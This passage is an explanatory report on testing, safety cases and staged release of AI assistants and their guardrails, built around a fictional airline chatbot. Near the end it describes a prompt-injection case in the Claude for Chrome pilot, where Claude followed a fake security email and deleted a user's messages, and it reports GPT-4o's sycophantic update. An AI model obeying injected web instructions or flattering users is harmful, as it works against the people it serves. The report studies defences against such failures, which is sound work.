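The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate that remains plausible is

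p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound. To claim that fewer than 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a violation, the airline needs about 300,000 conversations without one. If it finds one violation, it needs about 474,000, and if it finds two, about 630,000.

The airline would want a claim this strong for its most serious hazard, revealing another passenger's booking. Without the restriction on the booking tool, such a leak would happen in about 1 in 100,000 conversations. A run of 300,000 conversations without a leak would therefore show only that leaks are rarer with the restriction than without it. Showing that they are ten times rarer would take three million conversations without a leak, which is three months of traffic.

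An assistant that only just meets the target, with a true violation rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 95% chance of failing such a test by producing at least one violation in a run of 300,000. To have an even chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 433,000.

The labels also have to be right. People would need 10,000 hours to read 300,000 conversations at two minutes each. If the airline uses a judge that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, staff have to read only the 3,000 or so that it flags. But because the judge misses some violations, the airline needs about 333,000 conversations to support the same claim. If the judge missed half of all violations, the airline would need 600,000.

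### The same arithmetic for cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Some deaths are likely, though, and estimating a rate this low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles can give useful evidence about them.

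Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. That is less than 275 million, and Waymo changed its software during that time. It had started carrying passengers years earlier, so it must have based that decision on other evidence.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

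Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean run says about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, they derived this rule:

chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the length of the clean run so far. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. By the same rule, an airline that has seen 300,000 clean conversations has a 50% chance of seeing 300,000 more, and only a 23% chance of a clean month. This is consistent with the 95% bound, because a rate just below 1 in 100,000 would still mean nearly ten violations a month.

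Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of only 3.6. Faults that often cause failures show up first, leaving those that rarely do. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a clean run before the fix is weaker evidence about the system after it.

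### Why chat is easier to test in some ways and harder in others

The airline handles 300,000 conversations in nine days. Simulating that many at the speed Nubank reported would take about three weeks, or less on several machines. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that testing a complete system may be feasible where developers can automate the tests. Butler and Finelli were pessimistic about testing but found a similar exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, but a chatbot is much closer to the slower system. They also warned that checking whether an answer is right can take longer than producing it, which is the airline's main difficulty.

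The harm is often milder too. A wrong fare promise costs the airline about $800, and the airline can compensate the passenger. Its limits allow about 1 violation in 10,000 conversations, a rate it can measure in ordinary traffic.

However, test conversations often aren't independent. Suppose the airline makes its 300,000 test conversations by rewording 1,000 scenarios 300 times each. If every wording of a scenario passes or fails together, the airline has in effect run only 1,000 tests, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The right bound is probably between these two figures, and the airline can't tell where without studying how often rewording changes the result.

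The mix of conversations can also change after the test. Suppose 1% of the 300,000 clean conversations involved stranded passengers. Those 3,000 conversations support an upper bound of only 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate for stranded passengers. If a storm strands half of the people who contact the assistant one week, the airline can't rule out an overall violation rate of about 1 in 2,000 that week, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

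Evidence from the old conditions still adds some confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for self-driving cars. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions and none in the old ones, an assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to 89.9%, and adding more of them makes hardly any difference.

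None of these calculations apply to attackers, who choose their messages in order to cause failures.

### How prior knowledge reduces the testing

Aircraft do get approved, so regulators must rely on more than testing. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers also identify the hazards, write requirements that deal with them, and show that the design meets the requirements and that the program matches the design. This work gives them reasons to think that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If they are 95% confident of that, testing has to address only the remaining 5% of doubt.

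A method called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) turns this confidence into a prediction. The assessor states a probability, θ, that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, the assessor assumes that it fails at whatever rate, p, makes the prediction worst. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m will also be clean is at least the lowest value, over all p, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n+m)] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

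Bloomfield and Rushby say that with prior confidence of this kind, n clean hours make another 10n likely. The formula shows how much this depends on θ:

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults (θ) | Lowest chance that the next 10n tests are clean |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the assessor was already 95% sure that the system would never fail, and the tests added about one percentage point. Most of the apparent tenfold gain therefore comes from the engineering work that justified the 95%.

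The evidence may still fall short of the target for a system's whole lifetime, so Bloomfield and Rushby describe "bootstrapping", or building confidence one period at a time. An aircraft system may have to run for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are in use. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that first year. A first year without failures helps justify a busier second one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues adapted this to self-driving cars by tying each stage of deployment to a calculated lower bound on the chance that the next period will be free of failures.

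### Why learned components may not qualify

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems built on machine learning can use this shortcut. Engineers are confident in a conventional program because they understand why it works. Nobody can yet explain a neural network's behaviour in enough detail to show that it always meets a requirement. Developers hope that a network that does well on its training examples will do well on similar ones, but a tiny change to an input can sometimes change the output completely.

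The airline's problem is even simpler because it knows that its model breaks the policy in about 1 conversation in 1,000 and that its guardrail misses some of these violations. Its θ is therefore zero, which puts it in the last row of the table. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly assumes a failure rate above zero for car software, because its failures have already killed people. The paper therefore aims for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

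An assessor can use a version of CBI that starts from confidence that the failure rate is very low, rather than confidence that the system is perfect. But that confidence also has to come from evidence other than the tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that this evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs, and suggests adding conventional safety systems that engineers can verify.

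Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that a language model's statements match the facts of a situation only by chance and statistical association, which is hard to reconcile with what models can do now. Their doubt about the shortcut doesn't depend on that claim, because a highly capable model can still have faults that nobody knows about. They are less strict about applications that don't threaten lives, which probably include the airline's assistant. For these, they think representative testing might provide enough assurance when combined with carefully chosen training data, checks while the system runs, and a second system built differently from the first.

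### Why layers of protection do not simply multiply

The airline's model breaks the policy in 1 conversation in 1,000, and its guardrail missed 10% of violations in the trial. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the guardrail misses 10% of the violations that this model actually commits:

chance that a violation gets through = chance that the model errs × chance that the guardrail misses that error

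If the guardrail misses half of the cases that the model gets wrong, the violation rate is 1 in 2,000. That would mean 500 violations a month instead of 100, costing $400,000 instead of $80,000.

Littlewood and Strigini explain how this can happen even when different people build the two parts. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input is a sign that another may fail on it too. Suppose 20,000 of the airline's monthly conversations depend on an ambiguous fare rule. The model gets 2.5% of these wrong, which accounts for 500 of its 1,000 violations. The guardrail also misapplies the rule and misses 450 of those 500. It misses only 50 of the other 500, so its overall miss rate is 50%. A test set with few questions about that rule could still show a miss rate close to 10%.

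The parts may also rely on the same information. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize car safety systems that share the main system's picture of the road, because neither system can detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. The airline's output check compares each draft with the passages the application retrieved. If the search returns last year's fare page, the model repeats last year's deadline and the check finds that the page supports it. Giving the check direct access to the current fare table would remove this shared weakness.

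Experiments have confirmed that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed together so often that the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

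For aircraft software, testing can't show whether different versions of a program fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce a single joint failure.

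The airline's errors are frequent enough to measure. Tested on 20 of the model's own mistakes, a guardrail with a 10% miss rate would miss about two, and one with a 50% miss rate would miss about ten. Finding those 20 mistakes means checking about 20,000 ordinary conversations, but they make a far more useful test than another set of violations invented by staff.

### Simple guards around a model nobody trusts

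Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surround them with conventional software that engineers can verify. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back at the boundary. The AI can then do anything inside the area without making the drone unsafe.

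The airline's limit on total refunds is a guard of this kind. It uses only the booking number, the amounts and the approval record, so engineers can test every condition and read every line of the code. The restriction on the booking tool works the same way. Checking these two guards might take a few days and would give the airline better evidence than millions of clean conversations, if the sign-in system and payment records are reliable.

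No such guard exists for misleading statements about fares, because detecting them requires interpreting what a sentence means. Automatic braking in cars has the same difficulty. A simple radar can trigger the brakes when something is directly ahead, but it misses some hazards, and too many false alarms would make the car unpleasant or dangerous.

Sometimes developers can change the product so that a simple guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing a road. Similarly, the airline could stop its model from writing deadlines. The model would pick the relevant fare rule, and ordinary code would copy the deadline from the fare table into the reply. The model could still pick the wrong rule, but it could no longer give a 90-day deadline that isn't in the table.

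Guards that use AI are still useful. Nuclear power stations usually have a control system for normal operation, a second system that steps in when the plant nears its safety limits, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a high standard. The second system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer, even though it is not reliable enough to guarantee safety. Similarly, a classifier that catches dubious refund requests early could reduce the number of cases the airline's staff have to review.

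### Safety cases and how Waymo decides

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly, and must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Reviewers can then challenge a specific step in the argument, which is much harder to do with only a folder of test results.

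UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, applies this approach to self-driving vehicles. As Waymo (2020) describes it, developers set specific goals and provide arguments and evidence that the vehicle meets them. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or a design process. Developers are expected to avoid unreasonable risks, since no form of transport is free of risk.

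Waymo has published more about its own release decisions than most companies. In its 2020 account, an important source of evidence is a simulated deployment, which estimates how the software would perform without a driver in a particular area. Waymo either runs the software on recordings of earlier drives or has it drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. When the person takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. They compare the predicted collisions with a benchmark for human drivers, giving the most weight to severe collisions.

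Waymo (2023) described how it builds a safety case. According to *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), the company reviews whether the claims in the case are reasonable and sufficient, and whether the evidence for them is sound and representative.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses. They include predicted collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with road rules, cybersecurity, and the handling of problems after release. One criterion covers cars that stop or get stranded when they should keep moving, which is roughly equivalent to a guardrail's wrongful blocks.

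Waymo sets or confirms its targets before each evaluation. It doesn't use a formula to combine the twelve results, because Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet add up such different risks. The owner of each method reports on it, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board also decides how to release it, including how many miles the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how quickly the new version spreads. It can therefore approve a smaller release when the evidence is limited.

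This is a sensible process, but outsiders can't judge how strict it is because the paper gives no numerical targets. The paper comes from Waymo, whose employees also carry out what the paper calls independent assurance. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

### A safety case for the airline's assistant

The airline's main claim could be that, for questions about its own flights in English and Spanish, the assistant lets through at most 1 violation in 10,000 conversations and wrongly stops at most 1% of acceptable ones. It also claims that the assistant can't reveal another passenger's booking or refund more than $200 on a booking without approval. This is a shortened version of the case:

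| Claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have identified the important hazards | Hazard list, analysis of refunds, 200 clusters of old chats | Situations that nobody has foreseen |
| The booking and refund limits always hold | Code review, tests of every condition, a copy of the payment system | Faults in the sign-in system |
| The model breaks the policy in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations | Replayed and simulated conversations with checked labels | Passengers may write differently to the live assistant |
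| The guardrail misses at most 10% of the model's violations | 20 misses among 200 test violations | **Weakest link:** few of the 200 are this model's own mistakes |
| The guardrail wrongly stops at most 1% of acceptable conversations | 10 wrongful blocks in 1,000 | Small sample |
| The assistant passes requests outside its domain to staff | Tests with medical, visa and foreign-language questions | Questions that are only partly outside it |
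| Attacks can't cause large losses | 200 hours of red-teaming, a daily refund limit | False fare promises have no such limit |

The marked claim is weak on both misses and wrongful blocks. The guardrail missed 20 of 200, which is exactly 10%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, it would have had to miss no more than 12. Similarly, 10 wrongful blocks in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.7%.

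The second, more serious problem is that the staff wrote or selected most of the test violations. If the guardrail tends to fail on the same inputs as the model, the overall rate could be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A larger test set of the same kind would fix the first problem but not the second.

The managers therefore shouldn't approve a full release on this evidence. They could approve a small one, in which staff check enough conversations to collect the model's real mistakes and run the guardrail on them. Even if the guardrail missed half of the violations, a release to 1% of the traffic would let through about five a month.

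*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) warns that a safety case is incomplete unless it covers deliberate abuse and what happens when a system leaves its stated environment. The last two rows of the table are there for that reason. Koopman also suggests that people judge a crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If he is right, passengers who read about a wrong bereavement deadline won't care that the other 9,999 conversations went well.

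### Safety cases for guardrails against misuse

A guardrail that blocks help with weapons needs a different main claim, because its failure rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how well it will withstand attackers. One starting point is Waymo's criterion for cybersecurity, which is based on how difficult an attack is to develop and carry out and how severe the consequences would be. It may also include how likely anyone is to try, where that information is available.

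The main claim for Anthropic's weapons guardrail could be that bypassing it would take more skill and time than most people seeking help with weapons have, and that the company would detect and stop a successful attack before it did serious harm. The red-teaming results would support the first part. The second part would need separate evidence, such as how long Anthropic takes to notice a planted attack and fix the weakness. That evidence would also have to cover jailbreaks sold privately, which the company might not hear about for months.

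Automated attackers such as Anvil can quickly make this kind of evidence outdated. The company should therefore list the testers' tools in the safety case and repeat the tests when better tools appear.

The case must also specify what the guardrail is supposed to prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have a separate, verified guard enforce this instead of relying on the language model's training. For weapons questions this isn't fully possible, because a guard needs AI to recognise a dangerous answer. Using several different guards can make an attack harder, but the company should test them by attacking them together. Multiplying their separate success rates would assume that they fail independently, and attackers will try to make them fail together.

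### Who checks the argument

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to launch, so someone without that interest should examine the case. An outside assessor needs enough access to test the evidence. With only the finished document, an assessor can find gaps in the argument but can't tell whether the airline labelled its 200 violations correctly.

Some AI companies already let outside organisations test their models. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With enough access, such assessors can look for evidence that a company may have overlooked or preferred to leave out. But they usually need the company's consent, and a company that sets the scope of the tests can exclude the most important question. If the assessors are allowed to publish their findings, readers can compare them with the company's own conclusions.

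Such assessors examine AI companies and their models, so their work won't show whether the airline's assistant misstates fare rules. For that, the airline could hire a testing firm such as Resaro, which tested Singapore Airlines' assistant. It should let the firm draw its own random sample of conversations and label them without seeing the airline's labels. The firm should spend most of its time on the weakest part of the evidence, by collecting the model's own mistakes and counting how many the guardrail misses. A favourable result would be more convincing if the airline agreed in advance to let the firm publish whatever it found.

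## Releasing in stages

The fictional airline's managers have ruled out a full release for now, mainly because few of their test violations are the model's own mistakes. They can collect the missing evidence by releasing the assistant in four stages: staff use, shadow mode, a canary release (a small share of passengers gets the new version first) and wider release.

People find reasons to excuse a bad result once a launch date is near, so the managers write down the rules for each stage before it begins:

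| Stage | Size | What stops it | Who decides to go on | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 2,000 conversations | Any refund over the limit, any view of another person's booking | Product manager | Switch the assistant off |
| Shadow mode | 20,000 live chats between passengers and staff | Guardrail misses 5 of the model's first 20 violations, or wrongly flags more than 230 chats | Head of customer service | Nothing to undo |
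| Canary | 1% of traffic for a week, then 5% for a month | Ten wrongful blocks in a day at 1%, or ten missed violations in the month at 5% | Head of customer service | Send passengers to staff |
| Wider release | 50% of traffic for two weeks, then all of it | Either error rate clearly above its limit | Senior managers | Return to the previous share |

The two events that stop staff use also stop every later stage. Anyone on duty may stop a stage, but only the person named in the fourth column may restart it.

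### Staff use

Employees quickly find the faults that make an assistant useless, such as a transfer that never reaches a human. Call-centre staff also know the fare rules, so they will notice a wrong deadline that a passenger would believe. But 2,000 conversations will contain only about two violations, too few to measure the violation rate. Employees also know the airline's jargon, and few of them will be stranded or grieving when they try the assistant.

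No passenger is at risk at this stage, but the airline is if the assistant can use its systems. The airline therefore gives staff invented bookings and a refund tool that can't move money. For the most capable models, staff use can be risky enough to need its own limits. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to delay a model's full internal release while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

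### Shadow mode

Shadow mode records a guardrail's decisions on live traffic without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues used it for Anthropic's weapons guardrail. ShadowAudit's *Observe Mode Rollout*, the instructions for a small guardrail tool, recommends logging every decision, then adjusting the rules, and then starting to block. Once developers have adjusted the rules to fit the logged conversations, they need new conversations to measure the result.

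This works well when an old guardrail still protects users while the new one runs. It would be a bad way to launch the airline's first guardrail, because a guardrail that only logs what it detects lets every violation through.

The airline therefore runs the assistant in shadow mode too. When a passenger writes to an employee, software sends a copy of the message to the assistant, which drafts a reply. The guardrail checks the draft, the software saves the draft and the result for staff to study, and the passenger sees only the employee's answer. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this copying "teeing" and warns that the two systems can affect each other if they share data. For example, if the shadow assistant used the live refund system, it could pay a passenger whom the employee had already paid, so the airline gives it a simulated refund tool instead.

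This stage can repair the weakest part of the airline's safety case, because the 20,000 chats should produce about 20 of the model's own violations. Staff can find many of them by reading the drafts that give a different price, deadline or condition from the employee's answer. This method doesn't depend on a judge that may share the guardrail's blind spots. The rule distinguishes well between a guardrail that misses 10% of violations and one that misses half. The first would miss five or more of the 20 about 4% of the time, and the second would do so more than 99% of the time.

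The same chats give a much better estimate of wrongful blocks than the earlier trial of 1,000 conversations. If the rate is 1%, the guardrail should wrongly flag about 200 of them, and the chance of it wrongly flagging more than 230 is less than 2%.

Shadow mode also shows how the application handles today's bookings and a busy Monday morning. It can't show how passengers would react to being answered or blocked, because they never see the assistant's responses.

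### Canary release

Google defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. The users who get the change are the canary, and the rest are the control. Netflix uses canaries for new versions of its streaming software. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes the usual procedure: a tiny, randomly chosen group gets the new version, and if it performs worse, engineers halt the release and restore the old one. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which promotes software for canary releases.

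The two groups have to run at the same time. If the airline gave everyone a new version on Monday and compared that week with the one before, a snowstorm could make a good version look bad. The airline also has to count errors separately for each group. If the new version raises wrongful blocks from 1% to 2% and gets 5% of the traffic, the overall rate rises only to 1.05%, which would be easy to miss.

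Each passenger should stay in one group. If the new version blocks a passenger and she opens another chat that uses the old version, her second, angrier conversation counts against the control group. The airline avoids this by assigning accounts, rather than individual conversations, to groups.

The first release has no old assistant to compare with, so the airline compares the canary with limits it has set. These limits remain useful in later releases because the old and new versions can share a fault. If both search last year's fare page, they will give equally bad answers and the comparison will show no difference.

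### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose the assistant is live and the airline wants to test a new version. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of conversations needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the worse rate that the airline wants to detect. The 7.85 comes from two common choices, 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, two identical versions will seem to differ 5% of the time. At 80% power, the test will detect a real change from p₁ to p₂ 80% of the time.

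At one million conversations a month, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Change to detect | Conversations per group | Canary at 1% | Canary at 5% | Canary at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks rise from 1% to 5% | 280 | 1 day | 4 hours | Under an hour |
| Wrongful blocks rise from 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 4.3 months | 26 days | 3 days |
| Missed violations rise from 0.01% to 0.02% of conversations | 235,000 | Nearly 2 years | 4.7 months | 2 weeks |

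A small canary release therefore detects nuisances much faster than rare harms. Across all the airline's traffic, the rise to 1.2% would cost about $10,000 a month, and the doubling of missed violations would cost $80,000. With the canary at 5% of traffic, the airline would need more than five times as long to detect the doubling as to detect the rise.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives similar advice for ordinary software. A canary release at 1% is meant to catch obvious damage, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and usually lasts between a few hours and a day.

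The airline can shorten the wait by using all the remaining traffic as the control. The canary then needs about 161,000 conversations to detect a doubling of missed violations, which takes a little over three months at 5% of traffic. It would still be unwise to rely on the canary for this, because a replay of past conversations can give an earlier warning.

The table also assumes that somebody notices every error. Employees can catch wrongful blocks because blocked conversations are sent to them, but a missed violation goes unnoticed until someone reads the conversation or a passenger complains. If a judge screens for missed violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, staff would have about 2,350 wrongly flagged conversations to read in each group of 235,000.

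### Setting the stopping limits

Testing a canary's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the airline tests for a difference after each of ten equal batches of conversations, at the 5% significance level each time, two identical versions have about a 19% chance of seeming to differ at least once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes Netflix's solution, a statistical test that stays valid however often engineers look at the results. Software can then stop a bad release automatically as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

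Simple limits still help detect severe failures. At 5% of traffic, the airline expects five missed violations a month and stops the canary release at ten. An assistant that meets the target would reach ten by chance in about 3% of months. If the true rate had doubled, the canary would reach ten in only 54% of months, so a month below the limit is weak evidence that nothing has changed. But if a fault switched the guardrail off, missed violations would occur ten times as fast as expected, and the canary would reach the limit in about six days.

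### When users like a bad release

A canary reveals only what its developers measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the favourable numbers.

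The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described user reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, the same kind of ratings its user trial looked at. Training that pushes a model towards pleasing answers will also improve its ratings in such a trial.

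The airline could easily make this mistake, because a passenger who is wrongly told that she can claim within 90 days will probably give the answer five stars. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor measure of violations, and staff have to check answers against the fare rules.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good, and may add a trial with volunteers who give direct feedback. Employees at the airline should likewise be able to stop a release if they can point to conversations that worry them. The airline should also practise restoring the old version. If that takes a day at full traffic, the faulty version will handle another 33,000 conversations.

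### Wider release

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) studied how teams at LinkedIn increased the share of users who got a new feature. The teams spent about as long at 5% of users as at 50%, often because they were waiting for a statistically significant result. Xu and colleagues consider this a mistake because small early stages are for limiting damage, and teams should leave them as soon as the risk looks low. An even split gives the most precise comparison, and it should last at least a week to cover both weekdays and weekends.

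They also argue that a small, slow release is not always safer. If a feature reduces revenue by 1%, releasing it to 10% of users for two weeks loses more money than releasing it to 50% for two days, and only the shorter trial is large enough to detect the loss.

The argument is less clear for the airline, because a longer trial brings in new passengers, whereas LinkedIn's users kept coming back. If a new version doubles missed violations, testing it on 5% of traffic for three months would let through about 16 extra violations, compared with 24 on 50% of traffic for two weeks, so the slower trial spares eight passengers. But if the new version halves missed violations, each month of delay lets through nearly 50 that it would have stopped.

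The reason to start small is that a release can fail in ways nobody expected, and a fault reaches ten times as many passengers each day at 50% as at 5%. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes an algorithm that uses the results so far to calculate how large the next stage can be, up to half of users, while keeping the risk within a set limit. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for building confidence one period at a time also supports this approach.

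Once everyone has the new version, there is no control group left, and the airline has to rely on monitoring. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to see whether an effect lasts.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Companies can also widen a release by gradually letting the product do more. Anthropic did both with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model click, type and fill in forms on websites. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page or email. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude followed instructions in a fake email from the security team and deleted the user's messages.

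Anthropic's staff used the Claude extension for Chrome before customers did. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) then announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan, explaining that internal testing couldn't reproduce the full variety of real browsing. The safeguards blocked Claude from financial sites and some other risky categories, and Claude asked for confirmation before it bought or published anything. In tests that let Claude act with less supervision, the new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

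Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". That is fair for an assistant that works without supervision in someone's email account. But the figure is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed, and it doesn't measure how often users encounter an attack. Limiting the trial to 1,000 people, with confirmations switched on, was a reasonable response to such a weak guardrail.

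In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. It reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) announced the extension's release to all paid plans. Claude could now take actions without asking for permission each time, after a classifier had checked them.

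By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one. With probes and the classifier running, none of the new attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards from November 2025, 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had changed some settings and its grading in the meantime, but most of the gap between 1.4% and 16.7% probably comes from stronger attacks. A release rule such as "below 2%" therefore means little unless it also specifies the test and when to make it harder.

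All these rates come from Anthropic's own tests. The announcements don't say how many attacks the pilot's users encountered or how many succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how much the pilot contributed to the later decisions.

### Holding a release back

Releasing a model in stages protects users only if the company is prepared to stop the release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can lose control of a model if nothing makes them withhold it at the first signs of trouble. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei, as quoted by Johnson, explains that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

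This is an unusually clear case of a guardrail delaying a product. It is separate from Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, which was not a response to a security incident, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The quoted passage gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how far short the classifiers fell or what would end the pause. Anthropic also set the standard itself and decides when the classifiers have met it.

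### Robotaxis and the Cruise suspension

In California, robotaxi companies need separate state permits to test with a safety driver who can take over the car, to test without one, and to deploy. Companies also limit their cars to certain areas and expand to new areas as evidence builds up. Waymo leaves the decision to expand to its Safety Board.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, moved back down these stages in 2023. It had a permit for 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles halved that number in August after one of the cars hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged the victim of a hit-and-run about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). Three weeks later, the department suspended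 both of Cruise's driverless permits but still allowed it to test with safety drivers. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information among the reasons, and KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

The regulator acted without waiting for a statistically significant rise in injuries. The airline should decide in advance which events will stop a release even if they happen only once, as it has for a leaked booking. The Cruise case also shows why decision-makers need to see the original evidence. Managers should read the conversation that went wrong, because the team that built the assistant may leave something out of its summary.

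Not all of this carries over to chat. A robotaxi on a few mapped streets mostly meets ordinary road users, but a website is open to anyone, so even a 1% canary can include attackers. They can open new accounts until one account gets the new version, and an attack that works on the canary will also work after the full release. Choosing trustworthy users doesn't solve this. In the Claude for Chrome pilot, the concern was people who write malicious web pages, and they didn't need to join. The airline should set its daily refund limit very low during the canary and raise it at each stage.

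Nobody monitors each conversation the way a safety driver monitors a self-driving car. At 1% of traffic, the application handles 10,000 conversations a month. Reading them all at two minutes each would take two full-time employees, and at full traffic it would take about 200. In the smallest stage, employees could approve every reply before the passenger sees it, but people who approve almost everything soon stop paying attention.

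Checking afterwards is more useful for chat than for driving, because a mistake in chat often takes longer to cause harm. An employee who reads a wrong fare promise the same afternoon can still write to the passenger before she buys her ticket.

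## Monitoring after release and retesting after changes

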